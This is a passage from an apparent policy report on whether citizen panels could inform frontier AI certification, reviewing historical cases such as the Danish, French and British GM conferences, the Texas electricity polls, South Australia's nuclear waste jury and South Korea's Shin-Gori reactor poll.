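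The recommendations may also understate what the jurors understood. According to *Nanojury UK*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, Doug Parr of Greenpeace said at the London event that the recommendations did not reflect the richness of the discussions. A certifier who received only the jury's final list would miss the reasoning behind it, which would probably help most in setting a threshold.

### Judging technical evidence

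Larger and more recent studies have improved the evidence on learning, but mostly for other outcomes. In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) analyzed experiments on 13 Citizens' Initiative Reviews, in which a panel studies a ballot measure and writes a summary for other voters. The experiments had more than 10,000 respondents and found that the panels' work increased voters' knowledge of the policies. The gains were fairly even across groups, though slightly smaller for racial and ethnic minorities and some income brackets. Because the researchers scored voters on facts, the gains are indirect evidence that panels can pass on technical information accurately, but they don't show whether the members would have caught an error in what the experts told them.

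*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compares 22 panels and finds that members reasoned significantly better when organizers combined early group-building activities with longer deliberation. This counts against asking a panel for a quick answer just before a model's release. But members can reason carefully from false premises, and in certification the premises are often in doubt.

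The evidence is also weak on how long any of these effects last. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a review of the research, points out that the evidence that panels change their members comes from surveys taken just before and just after the event. That would be enough for a jury that answers one question and disbands, but a standing panel that advised on one model in spring and another in autumn would need members who remembered what they had learned.

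A score of 5.27 out of six on definitions is therefore very weak evidence of a member's chance of judging a safety test correctly, which is the probability that matters in the Condorcet calculation. The organizers of the 2008 forum could have measured something close to that chance with little effort by putting a flawed toxicology study in the briefing and counting how many members noticed the mistake before revealing it.

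## Whether panels have changed official decisions on technology

An authority can ignore a panel even when its members understand the evidence thoroughly. A panel's influence is also hard to measure, because officials who follow its advice may have already planned to do the same thing. For example, a government might promise labels on genetically modified food, convene a panel that recommends them, and then introduce them. A tally of adopted recommendations would count this as influence. Recommendations that the government had not already planned to adopt are a much better test.

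It also matters which part of a decision changed. After hearing from a panel, officials might consider different harms, ask for different evidence, revise their estimate of the risk, accept more or less of it, reverse an approval, or monitor the product more closely. These changes correspond to the six steps in certification, and one can happen without the others. For example, officials can ban a product without raising their estimate of its risk.

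### How researchers measure influence

Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, sorted a panel's possible effects into four categories:

- Actual impact is a change in an authoritative public decision, such as a law, a budget or a regulation.
- Impact on general thinking is a change in how policymakers who did not take part talk about an issue, frame it or rank it on their agenda.
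- Training of knowledgeable personnel covers what the experts, organizers and other professionals learn from taking part.
- Interaction with lay knowledge covers what citizens learn, whether or not they sat on the panel.

Only the first category counts as uptake. The panel that Guston evaluated brought 15 residents together near Boston in April 1997 to consider telecommunications and the future of democracy. Some months later, his students interviewed 37 people, including nearly all the panelists and experts, and none could name an actual impact. Of the 20 professionals interviewed, 11 had learned something about citizen participation, but only three had learned anything about telecommunications.

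There were ordinary reasons for this. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before, the organizers had few links with the federal government, and several people thought the topic was too broad. The panelists had also heard about upcoming legislation and chosen to discuss other things. The organizers mainly wanted to test whether the format would work in the United States, so the result is weak evidence about a panel that answers a narrow question for an agency with a decision to make.

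Danish panels had a better chance of changing official decisions because the Danish Board of Technology was in regular contact with members of parliament. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed members by post and interviewed some in depth. According to Guston, Joss looked back at 13 conferences to find out whether their reports had led to laws or guidelines and whether politicians had found them useful in debates. Joss credited the 1989 conference on human genome research with leading to legislation. But such surveys depend on politicians' memories. A member may credit a panel with a law that parliament would have passed anyway, or forget where an idea came from.

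Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, reviewed the wider evidence and found that some Danish conferences prompted new or amended laws, while others had little or no direct effect on policy. The Danish parliament has no duty to consider the panels' recommendations. Outside Denmark, Hendriks found little evidence that panels substantively affected policy, often because they reported after the decision or lacked the backing of an official body. When parties, expert committees and a panel all recommend the same thing, it is difficult to tell which of them influenced the decision.

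### Danish decisions on gene technology and irradiation

Denmark held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament decided afterwards not to fund animal gene technology in a research program. The panel had a good chance to influence policy, since the technology was young and few companies had products to defend. But Marris and Joly (1999) point out in *Between Consensus and Citizens* that campaigners had already started a public debate. Members of parliament would have been under some pressure even without the conference, so the order of events alone cannot show how much the panel added.

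The decision was also about money. A member could vote against funding research on animals because the research seemed wrong or a poor use of the budget, without disputing any scientist's estimate of its dangers.

In May 1989, another panel met in the Danish parliament building to consider food irradiation, which uses ionizing radiation to kill microbes and insects. Parliament then adopted a policy against irradiating food, except dry spices, and Denmark kept to it in the following years.

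According to a document posted by the European Commission (2020), three international bodies, including the World Health Organization, concluded in 1981 that any food irradiated with a dose of up to 10 kilograys was safe. Parliament could accept that finding and still refuse to allow irradiation. People might object to irradiation because they see no need for it, or because they fear that producers will use it to make dirty food fit to sell.

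Norway offers a rough idea of what Denmark might have done without a panel. As of June 1989, Norway allowed irradiation only for spices, according to a list of national clearances in UK Parliament's *Food Irradiation*. It held no consensus conference on any subject until 1996, according to Marris and Joly's table. The European Union's common list later set much the same limit, with dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings as the only permitted category. Other governments were more permissive in 1989. Hungary had cleared onions, and the United States had cleared wheat, potatoes and pork. So the Danish policy was not inevitable, but a similar neighbor had reached it without a panel. The conference may have made the Danish parliament more confident in a policy it was already likely to choose.

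### Three conferences in March 1999

*Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compared consensus conferences on GM food in Denmark, Canada and Australia. All three took place in March 1999, so the state of the science was the same. Denmark's Board of Technology hosted the Danish conference, while a research institution convened the Canadian one and an advocacy group convened the Australian one, according to Hendriks.

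The 14 Danish members wanted very strict regulation of GM crops and foods but not a ban. They asked for controls on health and environmental effects, full information for consumers and measures against monopolies. They also wanted more public research, so that the authorities would know as much about the technology as the manufacturers did. This last request would suit AI certification well, since assessors often know less about a model than its developer does. But Participedia, an online database of public participation, has no information on whether any of these recommendations became Danish policy, even though the panel's host was well connected.

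The largest claim concerns Australia. Participedia's *Australian Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Food* (2015) credits the 14-member conference with the creation of a government body called Biotechnology Australia. That would be an actual change in how officials oversee the technology. However, the entry does not show that the government had no such plans before the conference, and its sourcing is careless. One reference gives the title of an article on diagnosing Crohn's disease. Hendriks's finding that conferences outside Denmark rarely changed policy is a safer guide for both Australia and Canada.

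Later Danish debates also give reason for caution. *Listened to, but not heard!* (Lassen, 2018) examined the Danish parliament's debates on GM food in 2002 and 2015. European policymakers had by then promised to consider "ethical aspects" as well as risks and economic prospects. Yet members of parliament did not take up some of the public's most basic concerns, especially the feeling that GM food is unnatural.

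Lassen was studying parliament rather than panels, and the 1999 panel mostly asked for regulation, so its members may not have pressed this concern either. But no parliament had more experience of lay panels on gene technology, and that experience did not keep the concern on its agenda. A regulator can turn a demand for labels into a rule fairly easily, but the view that nobody should make the product at all is much harder to act on, and officials may leave it out.

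### France's conference on GM crops

France provides the best evidence on what would have happened without a panel, because its government announced a policy seven months before the panel reported. In November 1997, a new left-green government authorized farmers to grow Bt176, a GM maize that the previous government had allowed to be sold but not grown. In the same press release, it promised a consensus conference, clearer labels, a committee to monitor GM crops, and a more open expert committee on their risks. It said it would approve no GM plants other than maize until the debate was over.

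The panel met in public in June 1998. Its members questioned 27 experts and then worked overnight for about 20 hours to write a report that observers summed up as "yes, but". Some members wanted a moratorium until the government had met the panel's conditions. On July 30 the government announced its decisions, which Marris and Joly describe as essentially the same as those of the previous November.

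| Panel's request | Government in November 1997 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable labels, and separation of GM from other food | Promised | A firmer promise in July 1998, with a national traceability system still at the study stage in 1999 |
| Representatives of society in the regulatory system | Promised in part | A promise of more transparency, but no major reform by 1999 |
| More public research on ecological risks | Not among the announced measures | Substantial new funds |
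| New laws on liability for later harm | Not among the announced measures | Not among the July commitments |
| No antibiotic marker genes in GM plants | Not among the announced measures | Refused in July 1998 in favor of case-by-case decisions |

The last two rows are the most informative. Liability was the only important issue the panel raised that the earlier public debate had largely neglected, but the July commitments do not include it. The panel and the government disagreed about antibiotic markers. Developers use these genes to identify the plant cells that have taken up new DNA, and critics feared that resistance to antibiotics could spread to bacteria. The government replied that this risk was minor compared with the effect of using antibiotics in medicine and animal feed.

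Senior civil servants told Marris and Joly that the panel had backed the government up, so the conference could have had influence even though the two announcements were similar. Marris and Joly largely agree. Not everyone in government had accepted the new policy, and the conference strengthened the position of the policy's supporters. In June 1999, France went further and called for a halt to new GM approvals across the EU, partly because rules on labelling and traceability were inadequate. The panel may have helped ministers keep this position when it caused difficulties in trade negotiations. But the government also had other reasons to keep it, since the coalition included the Green party, which had opposed GM crops before the election.

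Before any citizen had spoken, the promise of a conference also gave the government a legitimate reason to delay decisions on other crops while the United States and the European Commission pressed for approvals. Supermarkets, farmers and campaigners used those months to decide their positions. Similarly, if an AI company agreed to wait for a panel's report before releasing a model, the delay might matter more than the recommendations.

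Perhaps the most interesting change came from the new research money, which officials used to commission studies of how GM crops affect farming practices, what happens when farmers grow several GM varieties over a number of years, and the crops' social and economic consequences. Regulators had treated some of these effects as acceptable or irrelevant when they approved the crops. The studies fit the panel's report, which had asked for more research on ecological risks, but Marris and Joly found in their interviews that the foundations of all these developments were in place before the conference.

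Their wider history of consensus conferences suggests that this problem is common. Ten of the 19 conferences held outside Denmark by the end of 1999 dealt with GM organisms in food and agriculture. Most of those ten took place after 1996, when the crops had reached the market and the controversy had become serious. Governments often turned to panels because their existing policy had failed, so policy changes would be common after panels even if the panels had no influence.

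### The Texas electricity polls

The strongest case for a direct effect comes from a different technology, electricity, and a different format, the deliberative poll. In the 1990s, the Public Utility Commission of Texas required electric companies to take customers' preferences into account when planning how to meet future demand. Few customers had thought much about the subject, so eight companies held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998.

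*Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes the design. Each company had interviewers telephone a random sample, and roughly 850 to 1,500 people answered the questions. Between 170 and 232 of them then attended a meeting of one to three days, for which each received $150 to $200 in total. On average, those who attended were less than 8% of the people interviewers had tried to reach. Committees that included environmentalists, consumer groups, the oil industry and large industrial customers agreed on the briefing. Participants discussed it in groups of 12 to 20 and questioned experts before the second survey.

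Averaged over the eight polls, the share of people willing to pay extra each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (Galbraith and Price, 2013) puts the extra amount at only $2 to $5 a month. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) treats the figures as a measure of priorities, because people tend to pay less than they tell surveys they would.

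On other questions, participants in the first three polls came to attach less importance to using renewables, apparently because they learned that relying on them heavily would be expensive and perhaps unreliable. In Corpus Christi, participants' rating of building a fossil-fuel plant rose from 1.81 to 2.60 on a four-point priority scale, while their rating of building a renewable one fell from 2.57 to 2.43. In the other two polls, renewables stayed ahead, but participants became more favorable to a mix of energy sources. Participants seem to have wanted a modest amount of renewable power at a modest price, which was practical guidance for a company drawing up a plan.

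The companies acted on the poll results. UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998) reported unprecedented investment in renewables and energy conservation after the first three polls. A conference paper, *What Texans want from their electric utility*, attributed nearly $200 million of new renewable projects by summer 1999 chiefly to companies recognizing what their customers wanted. Luskin and colleagues call large investments in West Texas wind a direct result of the polls.

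Several of these judgments come from people with a stake in the method. Fishkin invented deliberative polling, and his center received fees from its trademark. Lehr and two of his co-authors had helped stage the Texas events. The polls also had no control group, but eight meetings with different experts produced similar results, so one persuasive speaker is unlikely to have caused the shift.

Pat Wood, who chaired the Commission, is a more useful witness because he began as a skeptic. Galbraith and Price say he told the first meeting, in Corpus Christi, that the market would supply renewable energy if customers wanted it. A participant slammed a hand on the podium and complained that Wood was not going to do anything. Wood later said of the change in opinion that day, "It really opened my eyes." He had not expected such a change in a port that served the petrochemical industry.

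But Governor George W. Bush had already told Wood to "get smart on wind". In spring 1996, before the first poll, a renewable energy trade group reported that Bush was urging agency heads to pay attention to the subject. The polls gave Wood evidence of public support for something the governor already favored.

In 1999, the Texas legislature required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2009, when the state had about 76,000 megawatts of generating capacity in total. *A Look Behind the Texas Renewable Portfolio Standard* (Hurlbut, 2008) reports that political leaders gave the poll results great weight. Hurlbut, a former economist at the Commission, thinks the requirement would probably have failed as a separate bill. It passed as part of a law that opened the state's electricity market to competition, and it helped win environmental groups' support for that law. Texas was on course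 to reach the target in 2005, four years early. Hurlbut credits much of this to the Commission's rules and the competitive market, so the later wind boom is poor evidence of what the polls achieved.

The companies' own plans are better evidence. No law yet required them to build wind farms, and Lehr and colleagues report that the poll results surprised both the companies and their regulators. Texas would probably have built some wind power without the polls, but the companies might well have started later or with less. The polls were spread over more than two years, so researchers should be able to check whether each company's planned investment rose after its own poll or at about the same time as the other companies' did.

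The Texas polls also had an advantage over the Boston panel because each company had a plan to file, paid for the poll, and knew that its regulator would look at how it responded. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring developers to consult a panel before filing their safety frameworks and to explain what they did with the answers.

### Did any panel change a risk estimate?

Sorted by certification step, most of the changes concern decisions and monitoring.

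| Step | What changed after a panel | Likely without the panel? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | France funded research on farming practices and on social and economic effects | Quite possibly, since the groundwork came first |
| Evidence required | France commissioned studies of several GM crops grown over a number of years | Quite possibly, for the same reason |
| Risk estimate | No documented change | |
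| Threshold | No explicit change, though Texas companies learned how much extra cost customers said they would accept | Companies would have had weaker evidence of informed opinion |
| Decision | Denmark refused funds for animal gene technology | Unclear |
| | Denmark refused most food irradiation | Plausible, given Norway's policy |
| | France approved more GM maize and held back crops such as oilseed rape for two years | Probably |
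| | Texas companies planned more renewable power | Probably later or on a smaller scale |
| Monitoring | France promised traceability and closer monitoring of GM crops | Mostly, though perhaps with weaker promises |

None of these panels is known to have led scientists or regulators to revise an estimate of risk. The French government rejected the panel's view of antibiotic markers. The Danish parliament restricted irradiation, but the international finding on its safety did not change. In Texas, the participants revised their beliefs after experts told them what renewable power would cost. Hendriks found that politicians, officials and other influential figures rarely changed their policy preferences after a panel, though many came to think better of lay citizens.

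Nobody had asked these panels to review an estimate, so this is not evidence that panels cannot correct one. The French organizers' eight-page announcement focused on how the conference would help the public understand biotechnology, and only one sentence referred to any effect on policymakers. Marris and Joly note that the organizers never mentioned that the scientific experts might reconsider their opinions.

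A panel could still change an estimate indirectly, by prompting research into a harm that nobody had studied. If the French research had found that growing several GM crops together caused unexpected damage, scientists would have had to revise their estimates, and a panel that asked for the research would deserve some credit. In AI certification, if assessors had tested a model only on single questions, a panel might ask how it behaves after weeks of conversation with a lonely teenager, though the assessors would still have to run the test and interpret the result.

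## Whether organizers, experts and interest groups can steer a panel

If a panel might affect a decision, companies, officials and campaigners all have a reason to try to influence it. A lottery makes it hard to court jurors in advance, as Bagg argues, but once chosen they depend on other people for their question, their reading, their witnesses and their timetable. Suppose a company wants a panel to approve the release of an AI model:

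| Point of influence | What the company might try |
|---|---|
| Question | Ask how to release the model safely, not whether to release it |
| Recruitment | Advertise for members among keen users of its products |
| Briefing material | Describe the benefits in detail and the failures in general terms |
| Witnesses | Keep the best-informed critics off the list |
| Facilitation | Give friendly witnesses more time and the last word |
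| Drafting | Insist on one report with no dissent |
| Response | Announce that the panel backed the release, and leave out its conditions |

Campaigners against the release could use most of the same methods.

A slanted briefing is evidence that someone tried to influence a panel, or was careless, but the members may have ignored it. Evidence that it changed their conclusions is much harder to find, because a researcher would need a similar panel with a different briefing, or at least a record of what members thought beforehand.

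### The 1994 conference on plant biotechnology

Britain held its first national consensus conference in November 1994, before GM crops became a major public controversy there. The 16 lay members included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*. Times Higher Education reported that they spent two weekends preparing seven questions, debated them with experts in public over three days, and then wrote an eight-page report without outside intervention.

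London's Science Museum organized the conference with money from the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, which funds research in the field. *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology* (Levidow 2009) reports that the council hesitated until the choice of GM crops as "the least contentious" area of biotechnology persuaded it to agree. The funders made clear that they hoped to increase public understanding of biotechnology and, with it, public support. Two members of the steering committee tried to keep representatives of "extreme" opposition groups off the list of experts, but they failed, and Sue Mayer of Greenpeace took part. According to one account Levidow cites, the chairman tended in the public sessions to treat speakers in favor of biotechnology as knowledgeable about almost any aspect of it, while campaigners had to prove their expertise.

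The best evidence that these attempts at influence had an effect comes from the drafting. The organizers told the panel to produce a single report, with no minority views. Members had asked one another who controlled the technology, and had raised research priorities and accountability. The report reduced these concerns mostly to safety controls and patents. But an eight-page summary has to leave things out, and the members may have preferred demands that a government could act on. They also opposed any extension of patent rights, contrary to government policy, and asked for compulsory labels on GM food, neither of which a funder hoping to win support for biotechnology is likely to have wanted.

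Levidow charged in 1998 that the conference was an attempt to "technologize democracy" rather than to democratize technology. In the 2009 article, Levidow complains that such exercises let citizens discuss how to manage GM crops but not whether farming should take a different direction. This seems a fair criticism of the 1994 agenda. It is less convincing as an account of how the panel reached its answers, because Levidow saw only the public conclusion and otherwise relies on other people's descriptions.

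After the report came out, several groups found uses for it. The organizers said the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support". A campaign group published extracts under the title "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel disagreed with the government. Environment officials thought the report would help them defend their regulations against industry pressure.

An organizer can alter a panel's advice afterwards, as happened with France's 1998 conference on GM crops. The panel proposed putting a citizens' commission inside the scientific advisory committee, but the parliamentary office that ran the conference recommended keeping the commission separate. Levidow thinks this change protected the image of scientific advice as neutral. Because the panel had published its own report, anyone could compare the two versions.

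### GM Nation?

By 2003 GM crops were a national controversy in Britain, and the government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a six-week public debate about them. Anyone could attend the open meetings or fill in a questionnaire. An estimated 20,000 people attended the meetings. In *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005), the debate's official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, report 36,553 questionnaire responses. The organizers also recruited 77 people, chosen to reflect the population, for ten small closed groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings the members read about GM crops and kept diaries. The organizers meant these groups as a "control" on the open meetings, which they expected to attract people with strong views.

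In the questionnaires, 54% of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in the UK, according to *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a page on GMWatch's campaign site. The closed groups did not want the crops grown soon either. But Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that they favored delay over abandoning the technology, were less certain of their views, and more readily saw benefits such as cheaper medicines.

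A random sample of 36,553 people would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The questionnaires did not have that accuracy because people chose whether to send one in, and collecting more forms does not correct for that. The closed groups were too small to measure how unrepresentative the open debate was. Even if their 77 members had been a perfect random sample, the margin of error would have been about 11 points.

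The evaluators' own survey, a better check, found that 36% opposed GM, 13% supported it and 39% were undecided, according to press reports reproduced in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. The evaluators concluded that outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings indicated. The gap between 54% and 36% is only a rough measure of self-selection, since the questions may have differed.

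The biotechnology industry alleged that "cluster analysis" showed campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this. Cluster analysis finds sets of similar answers, but people who dislike GM food for the same reasons will give similar answers without anyone organizing them.

Self-selection therefore seems to have made the opposition look stronger without reversing the public's view of early commercial growing. Some of the difference may also have come from how much people had thought about the subject. Over their two weeks, the closed groups became more worried about risks and more convinced of the medical benefits, without any campaigners joining them.

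But the organizers had shaped the closed groups too. They screened out people already involved in the issue, which excluded activists and much of the relevant knowledge. The groups' workbook set out opposing views, but the organizers had deleted the sources, so readers could not tell whether a claim came from a seed company or an environmental group. The evaluators doubted that unsourced information was very meaningful. An AI panel would have the same problem if its briefing included the claim that "some experts consider the safeguards adequate" without identifying the experts' employers.

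### Economists before a Danish panel

In May 2003 the Danish Board of Technology held a four-day consensus conference on environmental economics, which puts prices on things like clean air so that governments can compare the costs and benefits of protecting them. The topic is closer to AI certification than most panel topics are, because the citizens were judging a method that experts use to advise officials. It was already political, because Denmark's right-of-center government had promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute, led by the controversial statistician Bjørn Lomborg, that relied heavily on cost-benefit analysis.

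For *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) attended the conference, studied its documents and interviewed the project coordinator. The board chose to ask about the method's strengths and weaknesses, and the briefing opened by assuming that the method would become more influential. The panel concluded that economists' calculations could be a useful practical tool if certain conditions were met. Blok thinks the framing probably contributed to this conclusion, because rejecting the method outright would have looked naive. That is plausible, but no second panel was given a more open question for comparison.

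Nine of the 19 experts were economists. The most effective challenges to them came from a natural scientist and an environmental sociologist who could argue on technical grounds. The sociologist attacked the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits for each year of delay. At a discount rate of 1%, damage that will cost a million kroner in 100 years counts as about 370,000 kroner today (1,000,000 ÷ 1.01¹⁰⁰), and at 4% it counts as only about 20,000. The sociologist proposed a rate of zero, which would count the full million. The economists had to respond, and their responses showed the panel how much they disagreed among themselves.

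The panel's statement mentioned this disagreement and repeated other parts of the sociologist's testimony almost word for word. Blok judged that more general objections, from a conservation group and a member of Denmark's Ethical Council, were easier to dismiss. If AI panels respond in the same way, a critic who has built safety tests and can explain their flaws would influence them more than several critics who object to AI in general. Leaving that critic off the witness list could therefore greatly affect a panel's conclusions.

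The economists still kept much of their authority. The panel largely accepted that politicians should set the goals and economists should do the analysis. It wanted sociologists, psychologists and medical experts to help check the economists' work, but did not ask for lay people to join them.

The copied phrases are good evidence that the sociologist supplied the panel's wording, but weaker evidence that she changed its members' views. Members may have arrived suspicious of the economists after months of news coverage about Lomborg, and Blok had no access to their private discussions. The coordinator did say that members lost some respect for the economists during the conference because the economists seemed unable to listen to their concerns. Some of the economists made the same complaint about the citizens. Afterwards, the parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss the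 panel's statement, perhaps because the government had already committed to the method.

### South Australia's nuclear waste juries

The best example of a panel rejecting what its sponsor appeared to want comes from South Australia. In May 2016 a royal commission recommended that the state pursue a business storing other countries' used nuclear fuel. The state government first had a jury of about 50 people pick the issues that everyone needed to discuss. It then asked a much larger jury under what circumstances, if any, the state could take the waste.

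Carson's *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* reports that the second jury had 328 people, who met for six days over three weekends. The Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Waste* (2017) records that they delivered their report on November 6, 2016. Two-thirds of them rejected the plan "under any circumstances". They found the economic case unconvincing and saw no clear consent from Aboriginal people.

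Campaigners had expected the opposite. Green's article in an anti-nuclear newsletter, *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, describes the jury as part of the government's attempt to "manufacture support". Carson, who works for the newDemocracy Foundation, which oversaw the jury's design, accepts part of the criticism. The foundation had advised the government not to sell a particular outcome, but much of the publicity was one-sided, and facilitators were confronted with examples as "proof" that the government had already decided. If the publicity was an attempt to win approval, it failed, and Carson thinks it made jurors distrust the process.

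After the vote, supporters of the plan said that its opponents had captured the jury. The political scientist Haydon Manning, who had appeared as a witness, made the fullest case in a newspaper article, *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (2016). He wrote that jurors chose their witnesses from a list of 160 names put together by a group of 12 organizations. Five of the organizations opposed the plan and only a couple supported it. Jurors then added 40 names with no biographical notes. Each juror had five stickers to place beside the names on a wall, and some put all five beside one name.

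This was risky because a few jurors acting together could have boosted the names they favored. The 328 jurors had 1,640 stickers for 200 names, or about eight per name. A group of 16 jurors, 5% of the jury, could have put 20 stickers beside each of four names, well over twice the average. Manning was told that some jurors appeared to have done something like this, but gives no count.

The vote did not select an economist who could explain the royal commission's financial model. The organizers tried to correct this by adding Mike Young, who had chaired the commission's advisory committee on economic modeling. According to Manning, Young got 12 minutes, while economists opposed to the plan got more than 100 over the day. Young called it "the most biased process I have ever seen".

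Other evidence makes it doubtful that the witness list decided the result. The first jury had already questioned the business case in July, months before the sticker vote, although a post on a University of Adelaide blog shows that it too had heard from skeptical economists. Opponents also did not dominate every session. Ian Hore-Lacy of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, spoke on a safety panel of eight that addressed 200 or more jurors. He says in *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* that most of the panel's members complemented one another well and that all were positive.

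Recruitment is another possible explanation. The jury's minority report complained that the government had announced the question before asking for volunteers, which would have attracted opponents. Hore-Lacy cites a poll of 4,016 people in which 42.2% supported further investigation of the plan and 36.8% were against it. If nobody on the jury had changed sides, opponents would have to have been about 3.4 times as likely as everyone else to end up on it:

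(2/3 ÷ 1/3) ÷ (36.8 ÷ 63.2) ≈ 3.4

That difference is large but possible for a subject that some people had campaigned on for decades. Poll respondents and jurors also answered different questions, since a person could support further investigation and still reject the plan as it stood. Carson says that recruitment was remarkably free of bias and that about 5% of jurors held strong views, much as in the wider community. If the organizers had published a survey of the jurors' opinions from before the first weekend, it could have settled much of this argument.

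Jurors also faced pressure inside the room. Late in the process, some put red dots on their name tags to signal that they would vote no. newDemocracy noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. The lottery did not stop interest groups from reaching jurors once the work began. Jurors told Manning that links to Friends of the Earth material appeared constantly on the jury's online forum.

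The government did not immediately accept the verdict. Echo Education reports that on November 14 the premier, Jay Weatherill, announced that a referendum would decide the matter. Within months Weatherill called the plan "dead", according to an article reposted on the activist site Linksunten. By then the opposition also opposed the plan, so the jury was not solely responsible for ending it.

### Remedies

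The usual protection is an oversight group with members from different sides. This may have helped in 1994, when the steering committee stopped the attempt to exclude critics. But South Australia's oversight group of 12 organizations itself drew complaints. Such a group is hard to fill fairly when most organizations that care about a subject are on one side. For frontier AI, many of the best-informed candidates work for AI companies or receive money from them.

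Letting the panel choose its witnesses takes power from the organizers but may give it to a determined minority of members. When the South Australian organizers added witnesses to restore balance, they took back some of that power. A safer arrangement would reserve a few places for each side's own nominees, let the panel fill the rest, and give opposing witnesses equal time. ClimateXChange (2023) has published a brief for organizers on managing experts' contributions to citizens' juries, but such advice still needs testing.

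Publishing the briefings and hearings makes steering easier to detect. Manning could transcribe the South Australian economics session and examine its claims because the organizers had put the video online. Minority reports also help. The government could read in South Australia's minority report why some jurors distrusted the result, whereas dissenters on the British panel in 1994 had no official way to express their disagreement.

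None of this helps much if the question is too narrow. In the early 1990s, a German research center ran an assessment of herbicide-resistant crops with about 50 scientists, officials, campaigners and others. Environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds. The organizers refused, and the groups walked out before the assessment reached its conclusions. A lay panel could face the same restriction, although this assessment was not one. If a company asks citizens which safeguards a powerful AI model needs, they should be free to answer that a less powerful model would be enough.

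The remedies would be easier to judge if sponsors ran several panels at once. Carson thinks South Australia should have started with seven local juries of 40 to 50 people, which could have heard different witnesses, before bringing them together. His aim was better discussion, but comparing the juries' verdicts would also show how far they depended on the witnesses, provided each jury voted before meeting the others. If each verdict were as random as a coin toss, three juries would still all agree a quarter of the time, but seven would do so less than 2% of the time. Even if all seven agreed, they could share a bias, for example from a loaded question or the same misleading test report, so at least one jury would need to write its own question and commission its own expert review.

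## Whether a panel makes a decision more acceptable to the public

Suppose nobody steers a panel, its members hear good evidence, and they decide that a safeguard on an AI model should be allowed to fail once in a thousand attempts. Some people outside the panel will think that is far too often. Officials who convene panels often hope these people will accept the decision anyway because citizens like them made it.

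Whether outsiders accept a decision is a separate question from whether they should. A process deserves acceptance if it was fair and competent, but most people judge it on the little they hear. A slanted panel may gain their acceptance through good publicity, and a careful one may fail to because a newspaper calls it a stunt. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* argues that panels fall short of deserved legitimacy because citizens ought to demand justifications from their government, and a panel that serves the government's purposes can hinder them. Certifiers have a further reason to keep the two questions apart, because if a model is unsafe, it is worse for the public to accept its certificate than to doubt it.

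The satisfaction of panel members is poor evidence of what outsiders think. National Civic League's *Why Even the "Losers" Embraced the Outcome* describes a study by André Blais and colleagues in which members of an assembly accepted its outcome even when they were on the losing side. But those members had heard the opposing arguments in person and had a vote, which few other people ever will. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) surveyed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland, and only 264 said they had ever taken part in a panel.

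### South Korea's Shin-Gori reactors

In 2017 South Korea asked a panel whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, near the port of Busan. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on a pledge to halt construction. According to Power Magazine, the reactors were about 30% complete and had reportedly cost $1.4 billion. Moon's government set up an independent commission to consult the public, and Aju Daily reported that he had promised to respect whatever it recommended. Construction stopped in July while the commission worked. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* put the expected cost of the three-month pause at about 100 billion won ($88 million).

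The commission used a deliberative poll, the same format as the Texas electricity polls. It ran four rounds of surveys, which included telephone interviews with 20,006 people, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. It invited 500 people to join the panel. Participedia records that 478 came to an orientation on September 16 and that 471 voted after a final meeting on October 13–15. Members received a 70-page sourcebook by mail in late September. The commission wrote the chapters on the procedure and on nuclear power, and the main groups on each side wrote a chapter of arguments, so members knew whose claims they were reading. The closed groups in Britain's *GM Nation?* debate did not.

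On October 20 the commission announced that 59.5% of the panel's 471 members wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them. Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, reported that many people had expected a closer result. The head of the commission, Kim Ji-hyung, said that support for finishing the reactors had grown during the process and that many members in their 20s and 30s had changed their views. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which is too small to put the majority in doubt.

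In the last survey, 53.2% of members also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, while 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted it to rely more. At least 60 of the 471 members must therefore have voted both to finish these two reactors and to reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power. A panel on AI could also approve one model while asking for slower development in general, and a certifier that asked only about the model would miss the second view.

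Moon accepted the result. *South Korean president accepts public decision*, from World Nuclear News, quotes his statement that construction would resume quickly and his request that those who had supported his pledge respect the recommendation. He gave up a campaign promise, so it is hard to dismiss the panel as a way to approve what the government already wanted.

This is weaker evidence about the public, since a president makes such an appeal when some supporters might not listen. Opponents of nuclear power had also won a majority for relying on it less, so those who accepted the outcome may have been content with the overall result rather than impressed by the procedure.

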